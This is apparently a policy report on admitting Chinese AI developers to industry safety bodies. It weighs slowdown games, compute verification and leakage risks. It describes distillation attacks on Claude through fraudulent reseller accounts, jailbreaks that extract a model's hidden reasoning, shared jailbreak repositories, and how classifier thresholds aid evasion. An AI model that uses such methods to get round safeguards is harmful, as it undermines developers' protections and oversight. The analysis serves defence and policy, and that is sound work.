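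But leaders act on their own estimates of the payoffs, and many public figures describe a prisoner's dilemma. In September, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America could not stop AI development without losing its edge over China. A Global Times report, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

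### Which game each position assumes

Opponents of admitting Chinese developers mostly assume a prisoner's dilemma in which *q* is close to zero, because they think the Chinese state could hide a training run. President Trump's view that the leading country "wins" suggests an even higher payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 10, cheating would gain seven points immediately. At *d* = 0.6, even certain detection would take away only three, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

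Advocates of inclusion assume something closer to an assurance game, in which each side would slow down if it were confident the other would too. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 treated loss of control over AI as a disaster for everyone. If their governments share that view, regular contact could provide much of the confidence each side lacks.

Advocates of limited cooperation think the incentives to cooperate vary by subject. Each government has its own reasons to keep pathogens from terrorists, whatever the other does. The pace of general AI progress looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, and they would leave limits on it to governments that can inspect each other.

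Americans who want to slow AI down also disagree about China's incentives. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. An early pause makes sense if Chinese leaders would prefer mutual restraint but doubt American sincerity. If they see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is their best choice whatever the United States does, the pause gives them time to catch up, although Lifland's plan to resume limits how much.

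In a post on X on 6 December, Amodei said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" and added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters story. He also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the freeze, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), a Fox Business report.

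In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". By December, a week later, he still doubted that a pause was feasible but thought a worldwide one was worth attempting.

Amodei considers another outcome more realistic, in which democracies slow their own development and constrain China through security measures and export controls, while the Chinese government limits AI because it threatens the Communist Party's power. Each side would have its own reasons to slow down, so no bargain would be needed and Chinese developers would not have to join any coordination effort.

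### What membership would add

Membership in a safety body could make cheating somewhat easier to detect. Members would see each other's safety frameworks and test results, and a company that suddenly stopped answering questions would attract attention. But a company planning to cheat would control what it reported, so membership would raise *q* only a little.

Contact between American and Chinese engineers would help prevent false alarms. If a Chinese laboratory's model improved unexpectedly, American analysts might suspect a secret training run even if the cause was a better training method. Engineers who already knew each other could ask for an explanation before either government abandoned a slowdown agreement.

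Sharing some kinds of information could make a race worse. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the danger increased as teams learned more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind, for instance, has a strong reason to take fewer precautions. A safety body could reduce this risk by having members report their precautions but not the capabilities of their unreleased models.

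Membership could also build the confidence that an assurance game requires. Chinese engineers could hear directly from engineers at American companies which training runs those companies had stopped and why. But Chinese companies cannot promise what their government will do. If Beijing ordered a national effort to catch up, Moonshot's assurances to the Frontier Model Forum would count for little.

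American companies also have limited freedom to promise restraint. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful ways of coordinating the pace of AI are legally difficult and would need government support. Adding DeepSeek to an industry body would not remove that difficulty.

### What only checks on computing power could supply

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, housed in buildings that are hard to hide. Governments could agree to limit the computation in any one training run, register the chips, and let inspectors check how the chips are used. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed an agreement of this kind, led by the United States and China. The institute made verification central because the two countries do not trust each other, and conceded that the political will for an agreement did not yet exist.

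An industry body could help design such checks, but only governments can grant access to a Chinese data centre or its owner's records. Bucknall and colleagues rated verification one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together, so the two countries could develop the tools before agreeing on any limit.

Inspections and membership in a safety body might work best together. Suppose, using invented figures, that contact through the body exposed cheating 15% of the time in each period, and that inspections independently exposed it 30% of the time. Neither rate reaches the one third needed at *d* = 0.6, but together they would expose cheating 40.5% of the time. Membership could therefore matter even if it detected little alone.

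Chip inspections also work better for verifying some kinds of restraint than others. An inspector can count chips and may be able to tell whether they are training a large model, but it is much harder to see from outside whether a company is using a new model to help design the next one. Checking that would require people with access inside the company, such as the embedded evaluators Anthropic has accepted. The Chinese government would have to accept such evaluators in Chinese laboratories, and would want some way to trust those working in San Francisco.

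### What Chinese scientists and officials say

Senior Chinese scientists discussed the American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount". He argued that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post).

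Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, said that evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI development. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents.

But Gao said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is close to the American concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. A narrow limit on it would therefore have a better chance in China than a general slowdown. However, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will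 cross its limits.

These scientists advise the government but do not decide its policy, and none of them spoke for a leading developer. President Xi has called for human control of AI, and he repeated the call to Trump in Shenzhen. This is weak evidence that China would accept a limit on the pace of AI development, because China could pursue human control without slowing down.

Chinese commentators tend to attribute American calls for a slowdown to self-interest. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, called the slowdown an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said that Americans assume other countries will treat them as they would treat others. Global Times chooses experts who support Beijing's line, so its articles are a poor guide to private opinion, but they suggest that American companies would need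 to give convincing proof of restraint before China responded.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed

American companies can already point to some delays. On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay was short, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

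OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This kind of training improves a model by rewarding it for good results on many tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

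OpenAI added monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. A rival without this monitoring could use that computing power to train models or serve customers. Altman later said that slowing down had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

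Anthropic followed on 30 November by delaying the start of pretraining for its next Claude model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wanted other companies to do the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

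Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but Lifland estimates from modelling that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By the same modelling, if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. All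 of these estimates are very uncertain.

Outsiders cannot easily check such delays. After OpenAI's August announcement, internet users asked how anyone outside the company could verify its new safeguards (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Some suspected the announcement was marketing, and one wondered whether laboratories would start to use safety as an excuse when a training run went badly. Chinese officials could reasonably have the same doubts.

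The delays are some evidence that companies can restrain themselves without a promise from China, but they also suggest how far companies will go alone. Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to control them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 and, Axios reported, explained the decision partly by what would happen if one developer paused alone.

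Competition among American companies may limit restraint as much as competition from China does. In early September, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable rival. By then, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help develop a way to slow frontier development. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but agreement would be difficult. Customers who leave a cautious American company can also switch to Chinese models.

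### How far Chinese developers trail

Chinese laboratories' refusal to slow down would matter less if they could not overtake American ones for years. Most tests and estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on which ability was measured and who measured it. JPMorgan analysts, quoted by Qi, judged that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had come close to the best American models while costing much less to run.

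The gap in computing power is far wider. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. A training run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for one month would take about 14 months at Horinger if both sites used their chips equally well.

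These figures compare only two sites. Chinese companies also use other data centres, including some abroad, although the US government tightened its rules on those in November. Chinese models trail by only months despite such a large shortage, which suggests that their developers use chips efficiently, learn a great deal from American models, or both. The more they learn from American models, the more an American slowdown would slow them too.

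That dependence would weaken if AI systems took over more of the research. The developer with the most computing power could then run the most automated researchers, and the gap in chips might become a growing gap in ability. Automation could also make a Chinese breakthrough in training methods more valuable, because it would let the same chips do more.

### Why a follower may refuse and a leader may slow alone

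A global freeze would leave American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose mutual restraint is therefore worth 3 to the United States but only 0.8 to China, while mutual racing is worth 1 to each. China would then refuse the freeze even if it trusted the United States completely and inspectors could catch every violation, so more meetings between developers would not change its decision.

China may also welcome a limit on the leader if it expects to fall further behind, but it has less reason to accept a freeze if it expects to catch up, because it would lose that chance. Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States and Britain in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, partly because it could not afford to outbuild America. It came to resent the ratio, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

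Chinese newspapers say that China is closing the gap in AI, which makes a freeze unattractive. But according to the estimate that Anthropic cited in May, Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in chips in 2027. If Chinese leaders came to believe they were falling behind, they might prefer a limit to an open race. Tighter export controls could therefore push them towards an agreement, but could also convince them that America only wanted to hold China back.

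Negotiators could make restraint more attractive to a follower by setting the same ceiling for everyone. American companies would stop at a certain level of capability, Chinese companies could continue until they reached it, and both would then wait. But America would have to give up its lead, which Amodei and the Trump administration both want to keep. America would give up less under a ban on fully automated AI research, which would also fit the kind of restriction Gao said he could accept.

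The country in the lead can more easily slow down first. In the assurance game, restraining alone was worth 0 because a rival would immediately get ahead. A country with a comfortable margin can slow down for a while and still lead, so restraining alone might be worth 1.2. It should then restrain whether the other side restrains (3 against 2.5) or races (1.2 against 1). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises a similar argument by Amodei that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

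Anthropic's six-week delay would use up at most about a third of a four-month lead, or a sixth of an eight-month one. If every American company adopted the 60-to-90-day waiting period and Chinese developers kept their pace, a delay of up to five months could use up most of an eight-month lead and exceed a four-month one. American companies could therefore adopt waiting periods of a few weeks without China's agreement, but the years of slower development that Lifland considers necessary would require that agreement and a way to check compliance.

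## How much espionage and capability leakage membership would add

Chinese developers already learn a great deal from American companies, some of it without permission. Opponents of admitting them to safety bodies fear that membership would increase this capability leakage, the spread of knowledge that helps a rival build stronger models. The added risk depends on how much more would leak if they were members than leaks now.

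Suppose a piece of information has a chance *m* of reaching a Chinese developer by some other route and a chance *s* of reaching it through membership. If the two are independent, membership raises the overall chance of a leak by *s*(1 − *m*). For a testing method that American companies are about to publish, *m* might be 90% and *s* 80%, so membership adds only 8 percentage points. For an unrepaired jailbreak that three companies know about, *m* might be 20% and *s* 50%, so membership adds 40 points. These figures are invented, but they show how a safety body could share some information very freely while adding little to the chance of a leak.

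### What leaks already

Much of the knowledge moves legally. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese developer 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced deep learning, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. Researchers everywhere could read about the method. American companies also publish papers, safety frameworks and sometimes whole models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

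The clearest proven case of knowledge theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the chips, software and networking in Google's AI supercomputers. According to prosecutors, he pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. During that period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

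Ding had access as a Google employee, so keeping Chinese developers out of a safety body would not have hindered him. He also took nothing that such a body would normally handle, since discussions of jailbreaks or biological weapons tests don't require Google's designs for connecting thousands of chips.

The largest accusations concern distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI told the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting round its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Google disclosed that month that an attack had sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reported.

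Anthropic gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
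| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the coordination of tools |

The companies averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach alone. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so they bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

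On 8 September, the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

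China denied all this. The foreign ministry called the accusations smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called them groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that some American companies have distilled Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). In the reported statement, the ministry defended distillation in general but did not address the fraudulent accounts.

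### How good the published evidence is

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence" from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with its published product plans. But Anthropic only described this evidence, and it published just one sample prompt, an approximation of those it had seen. The prompt is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which looks harmless alone but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts. Outsiders cannot check the attribution without Anthropic's records, which contain customer data and would show the companies how Anthropic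 caught them.

The agencies' advisory is more sweeping and in places less careful. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, yet the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may account for some of this, but the dates as printed can't all be right. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Distilling it would count as authorised under the industry's own definition. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot name models and skills but give no account records or samples of traffic.

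Even so, the central accusation is plausible. Two competing companies and the government have described similar conduct, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that the company would be embarrassed if it were wrong. How much Chinese developers gain from distillation is much less certain. By October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the government's measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

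### What distillation can and cannot transfer

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, explains the main techniques. A developer can ask a strong model to write out its reasoning on hard problems and then train a weaker model on the results. It can also submit its own model's reasoning for criticism and infer from the corrections how the stronger model approaches a problem. Or it can have the stronger model grade answers and explain the grades. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in this last way, with the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

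The volume of copied text is a poor guide to its value. At 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 150 million tokens, about 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pretrained V3. But developers use distilled answers late in training, when a small set of good examples can greatly change a model's behaviour. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Stanford's Alpaca, which The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* describes as one of the first cases, used 52,000.

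But distillation has limits. A developer that distils its own model can use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, while an outsider usually sees only the finished text. Companies also hide most of their models' full reasoning, so outsiders have to reconstruct it. The result depends on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training. Distillation doesn't give the copier the weights, the chips or the original developer's training method. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the copiers can't reproduce American models' full capabilities but can sell similar products more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Decoder reported that American officials estimate American laboratories lose billions of dollars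 a year in revenue to such copying.

Distillation mostly fails to carry over a model's safeguards. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that it transfers a model's capabilities but not its protections (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Kratsios accused the copiers of stripping out protections on purpose. They may not need to, because a model trained on thousands of correct programs and no refusals will program well and seldom refuse.

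Chinese developers can already acquire abilities from American models through distillation, without joining a safety body. Membership would mainly offer them the tests and protections that distillation does not transfer.

### Why the accused companies cannot help catch themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum since April 2026, and they have good reason to. A company that wants to copy several models spreads its requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, so each victim sees only part of the campaign. Members can detect the campaign by comparing what they see, for instance when the same payment method turns up at two companies. The September advisory recommends this kind of comparison.

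Sharing detection methods would be useless if the company doing the copying were also a member. If Moonshot learned that investigators had matched details in its requests to its senior staff, it would remove those details. The agencies also advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, according to the advisory, and a member that knew how other members altered their answers could discard the altered ones.

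Choosing a different Chinese candidate would not easily solve this. The advisory accuses StepFun and all five of the developers usually discussed as possible Chinese members. Tencent is not among those accused, but giving it evidence against other Chinese developers would still be awkward.

The Frontier Model Forum would therefore have to adopt tiered membership or exclude Chinese developers altogether. Tiers look feasible because the Forum intends to try sharing information with non-member companies, which would require it to decide who receives what. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum said it would begin with other frontier developers, but did not say whether any of them would be Chinese.

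The American and Chinese governments could also remove part of the obstacle by agreeing on what counts as permitted distillation. A company could then at least promise to obey the rule before it applied to join. The Chinese commerce ministry said in September that it was willing to hold professional discussions with Washington. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the two governments could discuss distillation at later meetings of their AI dialogue.

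### Leakage by type of material

Frontier Model Forum members may use the information they share with each other only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing their own models, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. A broader safety body would discuss testing methods and security practices as well as the flaws, threats and worrying capabilities that Forum members report.

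The table shows estimates of how much each kind of material would help a Chinese recipient and how much membership would add to existing leakage. Nobody has measured either, so the ratings are judgements. They assume that a body shares the material in full with every member.

| Material | Helps build stronger models | Helps evade detection | Helps attack members | Added leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
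| Evaluation methods | A little | No | No | Low |
| Test questions and grading guides | Yes | No | No | Moderate |
| Unrepaired jailbreaks | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | High |
| General security practices | No | No | A little | Low |
| Details of one company's defences | Only if they lead to theft | Yes | Yes | High |
| Safeguard designs | No | Yes | A little | Moderate |
| Unreleased capabilities | A little | No | No | Moderate, for weeks or months |
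| Evidence on distillation | Yes, by letting copying continue | Yes | No | High |

Developers describe most of their evaluation methods in safety frameworks and in the reports they publish with new models, and Britain's AI Security Institute gives away its testing software. A Chinese company that learned these methods in a meeting would save some effort and perhaps a few months.

Sharing test questions and grading guides could leak capabilities because a developer can train on them. A guide that specifies what separates a good answer from a poor one can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek allegedly sought to use Claude for the same purpose. A safety body's guide would cover dangerous subjects in particular. The Forum has already used its sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad purposes. A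 recipient could use these datasets to train its model to refuse harmful requests better, or to find out which requests American models refuse.

*Red-team findings.* Forum members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks don't help a rival make its model more capable, but a prompt that gets a model to reveal its hidden reasoning can, because distillers want that reasoning for training data. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. A report of such a prompt would be both a safety warning and a tool for copying, and it would be more useful to Moonshot than almost anything else on the list. Chinese engineers can search for jailbreaks themselves, but with a confidential repository they could skip the search and see which ones still work. A leak of software flaws would do similar harm until someone fixed them.

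*Security practices.* Meserole told Congress that securing frontier AI mostly calls for established measures such as access controls, monitoring and attempts to break into one's own systems. Competent security engineers in China already know these measures, but it would help a thief to know which ones a particular company has neglected. Bucknall and colleagues think that the specific measures protecting a company's weights must stay confidential, although rivals could develop standards for protecting weights together. A theft is unlikely, but the harm would be very large because stolen weights would give a rival the whole model without any need to distil it. Safety work rarely requires members to exchange details of their own security.

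Companies have published research on the classifiers that screen dangerous requests, so the general approach is already public. The examples used to train a classifier and the score at which it blocks a request are usually secret, and both would help someone evade it. Attackers can also work out what gets blocked through trial and error, but they lose accounts in the process. However, a Chinese developer that copied the design could protect its own hosted service, which fewer criminals would then find useful.

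If Anthropic had told a safety body about its Mythos model's hacking ability in early 2026, before the release, every member would have learned that such a model was possible, but not how Anthropic built it. The news would still help a company that is short of chips, because the company could use its chips on a line of research it knew would work. Anthropic disclosed the ability in April anyway, so such a leak would give members a head start only until the announcement. That head start could grow if companies keep more of their strongest models to themselves.

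The ratings fall sharply if the body shares less. Under the limited membership that Bucknall and colleagues' work supports, Chinese companies would receive methods and general practices but none of the material rated high. This would add little to what Chinese developers can already read.

### Whether exclusion has protected much

All the losses described above happened while Chinese developers were outside the Frontier Model Forum, and they continued after the Forum's members began to cooperate against distillation. In late October, reports alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, 2026). A month later, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both shutting Moonshot out and that it had started to distil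 models from Google and Meta (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

Those reports suggest that the defences can make a copier change targets but can't stop it. All four American companies belong to the Forum, so Moonshot was moving from one member to another. A developer can also avoid the defences, without ever opening an account, by buying records of other people's conversations with American models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks.

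Supporters of exclusion shouldn't claim that it prevented losses that happened anyway, but exclusion from a safety body was never a defence against distillation or insider theft. It protects what members tell each other. It may have done so, since no public report describes the Forum's jailbreak repositories or threat intelligence reaching a Chinese developer. The lack of reports is weak evidence, though, because outsiders would probably not hear of such a leak.

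The accusations also support exclusion by giving reason to doubt that these companies would follow the Forum's rules. Anthropic says three Chinese companies broke Claude's terms of service on a huge scale while disguising who they were. The Forum's limits on how members use information are also contractual promises, and members would struggle to detect a breach inside a laboratory in Beijing or enforce an American court's judgment there. Membership would give a company something to lose if the others caught it breaking the rules. Whether that would be enough to deter it depends on how much it valued membership, and the alleged copying was worth a lot.

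Antitrust law already makes the Forum's members cautious with each other, and Meserole told Congress that they need clear guidance on export control law as well. Until they have it, they would probably tell a Chinese member less than the law allows.

Information would also leak in both directions. A Chinese member that reported a dangerous capability in an unreleased model would give American companies the same early notice it could get from them. Moonshot might have to explain how it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data while keeping most of the model's programming skill, which its competitors would like to know. American companies still have more to lose overall because their models are ahead.

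### How to measure the difference

When the Forum begins sharing with non-members, it could easily test its members' fears of leaks. Suppose members have 40 jailbreaks they have already patched without announcing it. They share 20, chosen at random, with one new participant, withhold the other 20, and watch for attempts to use any of the 40 against their models. If 6 of the shared jailbreaks turn up but only 2 of the withheld ones, sharing has apparently raised the leak rate from 10% to 30%.

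With so few jailbreaks, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. With 200 jailbreaks and the same rates, it almost never would. Members could also word each jailbreak slightly differently for each participant, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. Members should run the same test on an American newcomer, because the argument for excluding Chinese companies depends on their leaking more than others do.

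To detect leaks of distillation evidence, members could record when they share each indicator, such as a payment pattern, and check whether suspicious traffic changes soon afterwards. A sudden change after sharing an indicator with one company would suggest a leak, unless it also followed a round of account closures, which the copier would have noticed itself.

Knowing how much Chinese developers already gain from distillation would also help, because any additional leakage from membership should be judged against that baseline. Researchers could train two copies of the same open-weight model, include 150,000 answers from a stronger model in the training data for one of them, and compare the results. Anthropic could let an independent auditor examine the records behind its accusations without publishing them.

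These tests would work best for jailbreaks and distillation evidence, which leave traces in American companies' own traffic, and badly for knowledge of unreleased capabilities. If a Chinese laboratory changed its research plans after a confidential briefing, American companies would see only a better model months later and could not tell whether the briefing had contributed to it.

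## Links to the Chinese state and the question of legitimacy

A Chinese member's ties to the Chinese state partly determine how far American companies could trust it with a confidential briefing. Critics call Chinese developers "state-linked" for four reasons: the state owns part of the company, the Communist Party has an organisation inside it, the company does military or security work, or the law obliges it to help the intelligence services. A safety body can deal with some of these links much more easily than others. Critics also object that membership could make such companies look respectable, whether or not they leak anything.

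### Four links to the state

A state shareholding gives officials a financial interest in a company and sometimes a say in its decisions, but the size of the holding doesn't reliably show how much influence they have. Chinese agencies have bought "golden shares" of about 1% in subsidiaries of several internet companies. These shares can come with a board seat and a veto over content. A city investment fund may own far more but seek only a return and some local jobs. A safety body could ask applicants to disclose these holdings and to keep state-appointed directors away from its confidential papers.

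The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to support the organisation's activities. Party organisations lead state-owned companies. In private companies, their official job is to guide the company and see that it obeys the law, and outsiders can rarely tell how much influence they have. Foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries have them too. Since nearly every large Chinese company has a party organisation, a safety body learns almost nothing about an applicant from the fact that it has one.

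Military or security work is a more direct worry, because a company with such customers has a reason to pass on what it learns about, for example, AI-assisted hacking. But an army can use a model without a contract with its developer. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Meta's open-weight Llama model, against Meta's terms of use. An army's use of an open-weight model is therefore poor evidence that it has a contract with the developer, whether the developer is Meta or DeepSeek.

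The legal duty comes mainly from China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help, and Article 8 requires them to respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, thinks foreigners read too much into Article 7, partly because the authorities had other ways to compel companies long before 2017. Donald Clarke, another American scholar, argued in a 2019 paper on Huawei that the wording hardly matters, because no Chinese company could realistically use the courts to resist the security services. Both views suggest that a safety body should assume a Chinese member can't refuse the authorities. China's rule on reporting software flaws adds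 a routine duty to the occasional one of helping the security services.

China's intelligence law applies to every company in the country, including Microsoft's subsidiary there. A safety body therefore has reason to be careful about what it tells either Moonshot or Alibaba, but the law gives it no reason to prefer the former.

### Four companies

Zhipu has the clearest state funding. In March 2025 alone it announced about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. The US Commerce Department blacklisted it for a different reason, saying its AI research advanced China's military modernisation. The department's blacklisting notices give a sentence or two of reasons and no evidence. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

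Alibaba trades on the New York Stock Exchange. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund under China's internet regulator had taken a 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. The stake concerned online video and web browsing rather than the Qwen models. The Pentagon's published case against Alibaba is based on other ties. The Pentagon says Alibaba is affiliated with the commission that manages state-owned companies, and contributes to China's defence industry through an affiliation with the industry ministry (Tang 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*).

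Alibaba answered in its lawsuit that it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with the commission. It said every company in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate." Alibaba has a point about the published grounds, which describe regulation more than military work. In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memo containing a much more serious allegation, that Alibaba had helped the Chinese army with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify this, and Alibaba called it completely false.

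DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a private hedge fund, and at first needed little outside money. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records of the army and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. Some of those records may describe only the use of a free model. The official also said DeepSeek had provided services to army research institutions, which would be a real link if true. DeepSeek did not respond. Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the same allegation had prompted a plan to blacklist the company.

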